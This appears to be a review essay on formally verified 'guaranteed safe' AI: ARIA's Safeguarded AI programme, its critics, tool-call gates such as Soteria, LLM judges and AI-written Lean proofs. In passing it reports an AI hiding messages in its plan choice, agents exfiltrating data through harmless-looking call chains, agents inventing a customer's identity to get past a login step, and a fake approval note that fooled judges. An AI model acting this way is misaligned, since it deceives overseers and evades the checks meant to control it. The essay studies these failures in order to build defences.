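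The proposal allows different levels of assurance for each part. At the lowest level, ordinary testing replaces the verifier and gives no quantitative guarantee. At higher levels, the verifier may estimate the risk with a method that approaches the right answer as computation increases, and at the highest level it proves a bound on the risk. The world model can range from a learned network that nobody can inspect to explicit equations that experts can audit.

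Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme that grew out of the idea, defends it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She has in mind a worst-case world model, with a monitor that switches to a simpler backup controller if observations contradict the model.

Ammann also considers an AI system that hides messages in its choice of plan. If 1,024 plans pass the verifier, the choice among them can carry ten bits of information. Requiring a proof that only one solution exists would reduce this to one bit, because the system could only deliver that solution or decline. Few practical tasks have exactly one acceptable solution, so she suggests the weaker requirement of limiting how much information the choice can carry.

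### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified that bugs would not crash the software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. The proof didn't cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

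Dickson's main example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make anything harmful. Dickson says that predicting what a new virus does to people would mean simulating a whole body of 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

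Ammann replies that we could use a cautious model to answer an easier question. A virus has to enter human cells to infect anyone, so it would be enough to check whether any of its proteins interacts with any protein on the surface of those cells. This check would also block some useful gene therapies. The question is easier, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson also mentions DNA inserted into cells by gene editing, which doesn't need to enter them on its own. Someone would still have to show that the protein model never misses a real interaction.

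Dickson next objects that a model of people would need to start from detailed measurements of them, and mapping a millionth of one human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann answers that a worst-case model doesn't need complete measurements. This is convincing for a power grid, where total demand varies within known limits, but much less so for one person reading an e-mail, because the range of possible reactions is too wide to prove anything useful. Ammann accepts this limit and considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

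The specification raises similar problems. Dickson doubts that anyone could define misinformation exactly, since even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context. Ammann replies that engineers can forbid particular states of a particular system, such as a grid voltage outside its limits, without defining human values. People can read and criticize an explicit specification, and AI can help by searching for cases the specification gets wrong. But she also says the approach addresses the danger of AI systems that can exploit human psychology, and a commenter asked how anyone would specify that. Her proposal keeps people from dealing with such a system directly, which could work if the system outputs voltage settings but not if it outputs written advice.

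Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for a verifier. Ammann largely agrees, but says the proof concerns the effects of the system's outputs, not its weights, as with a shield. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the approach moves the problem to showing that the world model is accurate, which is harder to answer. Ammann replies that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that this one makes them explicit. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

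A proof also has to be about the right machine. Dickson asks how buyers could know that their machine matches the one in the proof, down to its circuits. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, though buyers would then have to trust the hardware.

Some critics look for mathematical limits. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe, and a generally intelligent system as one that always matches or exceeds human ability. They prove that no system can have all three properties. The result depends on requiring the system to match human ability in every case. A gatekeeper that sometimes declines to answer doesn't meet that requirement, but it could still run a power grid. In *On the Computational,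 Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young reports that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, a result that also concerns the hardest cases.

### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the idea since 2024 through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. ARIA originally planned to give £18 million of that to a non-profit that would develop the machine learning for a gatekeeper, but it cancelled that part of the programme in November 2025.

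Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, explains the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was supposed to produce, and that he would probably have turned down every applicant.

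*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's new programme thesis of May 2026, adds a political reason. The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, but timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient. The £18 million went to open-source tools that let people and AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together.

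The first applications are in cybersecurity. About a decade ago, a US military research programme called HACMS put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and the software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. ARIA is inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team tries to break each system. Dalrymple's leading example is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems used to communicate over dedicated wires but now often use the internet.

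The programme has moved to the area where its critics had the fewest objections, though neither reason for the change is that modelling the physical world proved too hard. Dickson had recommended more work on verifying code. A programming language has exact rules, so much of a firewall's world model is true by definition, while a model of a river or a patient has to be based on measurements. Energy, transport and medical devices remain later goals. The programme ends in late 2027, and a convincing demonstration on a complex physical system will have to wait until the tools are ready.

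### Proving things about the interface

Engineers can also avoid modelling the world and prove properties only of what passes between the agent and its tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking every tool call outside the agent, so that the agent can't skip the check. The checker would allow low-risk calls, block forbidden ones, and refer uncertain ones to a person.

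Rules that check each call separately aren't enough. An agent might export a customer list to its own folder, compress it and e-mail the file to a supplier, and each step would look ordinary. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites a set of attacks built from harmless-looking calls, which succeeded more than 90% of the time. To stop them, the gate has to keep a record of what the agent did earlier.

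He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, write rules about the whole history of calls. In their airline example, an agent may cancel a booking only if it has first checked that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it, and the amount of a refund must come from the booking record. The system works in three stages:

1. The language model writes a plan in a small programming language, with branches for different results.
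2. A verifier checks every path through the plan. Each call must have valid inputs, the plan must never get stuck, and every path must obey the rules. If a check fails, the model gets an error message and can try again, up to eight times.
3. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule. The plan then shows the agent what it can do instead.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. The table gives the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6. "Other guardrails" refers to the best of three earlier systems.

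| Tasks | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without breaking a rule, no guardrail | Same, other guardrails | Same, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings (50) | 64% | 52% | 56% | 88% |
| Retail orders (114) | 54% | 47% | 39% | 90% |
| Files, documents and terminal (43) | 30% | 12% | 9% | 19% |

The improvement on the first two sets is large. On the third, Soteria completed eight tasks without a violation, compared with five for the unguarded model, but the unguarded model completed 13 if tasks with violations are counted too.

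No agent using Soteria broke a rule on any task. This result follows almost directly from the design, because the monitor blocks actions that break the same rules the researchers used to count violations. It doesn't show that the rules capture the airline's policy. He and colleagues wrote 24 to 41 formulas for each set of tasks, starting from a language model's draft. This took a few hours per set, and they still found wrong or missing rules while checking the results.

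The monitor also matters more for safety than the verified plan. With Gemini 3 Flash on the airline tasks, verifying the plans raised the share of tasks without a violation only from 54% to 56%, because the agent didn't always follow its plan. Adding reusable sub-plans raised it to 58%, and adding the monitor raised it to 100%. The plan is useful for rules about future actions, which a gate can't enforce alone. For example, one rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The verifier rejects plans that omit this step, and the system checks for it again at the end of the task.

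Blocking without a good way to recover can leave an agent stuck. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) used a second call to the same language model to check the agent's actions on similar airline and retail tasks. The checker caught as many as 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. After a block, they completed the task at most 21% of the time. Many violations came from agents inventing a customer's identity to get past a login step. The checks also made the models process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. The models were small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and the system let an action through after three rejected attempts, so the results are weak evidence about how strict gates would work on stronger models.

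The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that run-time monitors guarantee only the next step or few steps, while methods that verify in advance need a finite, already specified workflow. Soteria combines the two, but a task whose steps nobody can foresee has no complete plan to verify.

### Rules that need judgement

The rule about personal data depends on a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether a text contains any. A gate can apply the judge's answer every time, but the answer may be wrong.

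Ray had 23 judges score 132 short instructions, 35 of which were harmful, and used conformal prediction to set the thresholds. To miss at most 5% of harmful instructions, every judge had to block everything, because each threshold used only half of the harmful instructions, fewer than the 19 required for a 5% target. With a 10% target, one judge missed 1% of harmful instructions but blocked 78% of harmless ones. More data would probably allow a better balance.

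A larger sample wouldn't protect the judges from manipulation, though. Ray added a short note to each instruction claiming that an administrator had already approved it. Eight of the 11 judges in this test then let through a larger share of the harmful instructions, with increases of 20 to 60 percentage points.

Ray also ran an agent on 949 tasks that contained planted malicious instructions. Without a gate, 4.7% of the attacks succeeded. A strict gate reduced this to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls, and its effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. A few attacks succeeded only with the strict gate in place, because the agent tries something else when a call is blocked. Recordings of an agent without a gate therefore can't show how safe it will be with one.

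### What do AI-written proofs change?

In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro predicted that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. He also argued that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design new systems to be easy to verify. His prediction about proofs has come true. In *OEIS Open* (2026), language models proved open conjectures about number sequences in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step.

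A Lean proof can pass the basic check but rely on an extra assumption or prove a slightly different statement. *Lea* (2026), a system for writing Lean proofs with AI agents, guards against both problems. *OEIS Open* compiles each proof on a clean system that the AI can't reach, confirms that the statement hasn't changed and allows only three standard axioms. A second checker agreed with every accepted proof from one model, except for proofs of five conjectures. Those disagreements came from an unusual defect in the formal statements people had asked the AI to prove.

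The effort of verifying software by hand has grown steeply with its size, so engineers have mostly verified only small, critical components. If AI agents write the proofs, engineers can verify larger programs and prove them again after every change. It also becomes practical to replace a program that is hard to verify with a new one that comes with a proof.

But an AI-written proof depends on its assumptions as much as any other. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) uses Lean to check its theorems about what an agent may do, but says that Lean doesn't check whether the deployed system intercepts every action. *PerMIT* (2026) proves in Lean that, under stated conditions, attackers can't corrupt an agent's reasoning through its stored memory. The proof covers a simplified single-user program, not the version in which many users share information.

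AI can propose models as well as proofs, and it can look for situations that a model leaves out. But someone still has to measure the brakes or test the sandbox to find out whether the model is true. In the thesis, Ammann expects that as proofs get easier, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. For an airline's booking rules, that means comparing 24 formulas with a written policy, which takes a few hours. Nobody has a comparable way to check a model of how the airline's customers will react to an e-mail.
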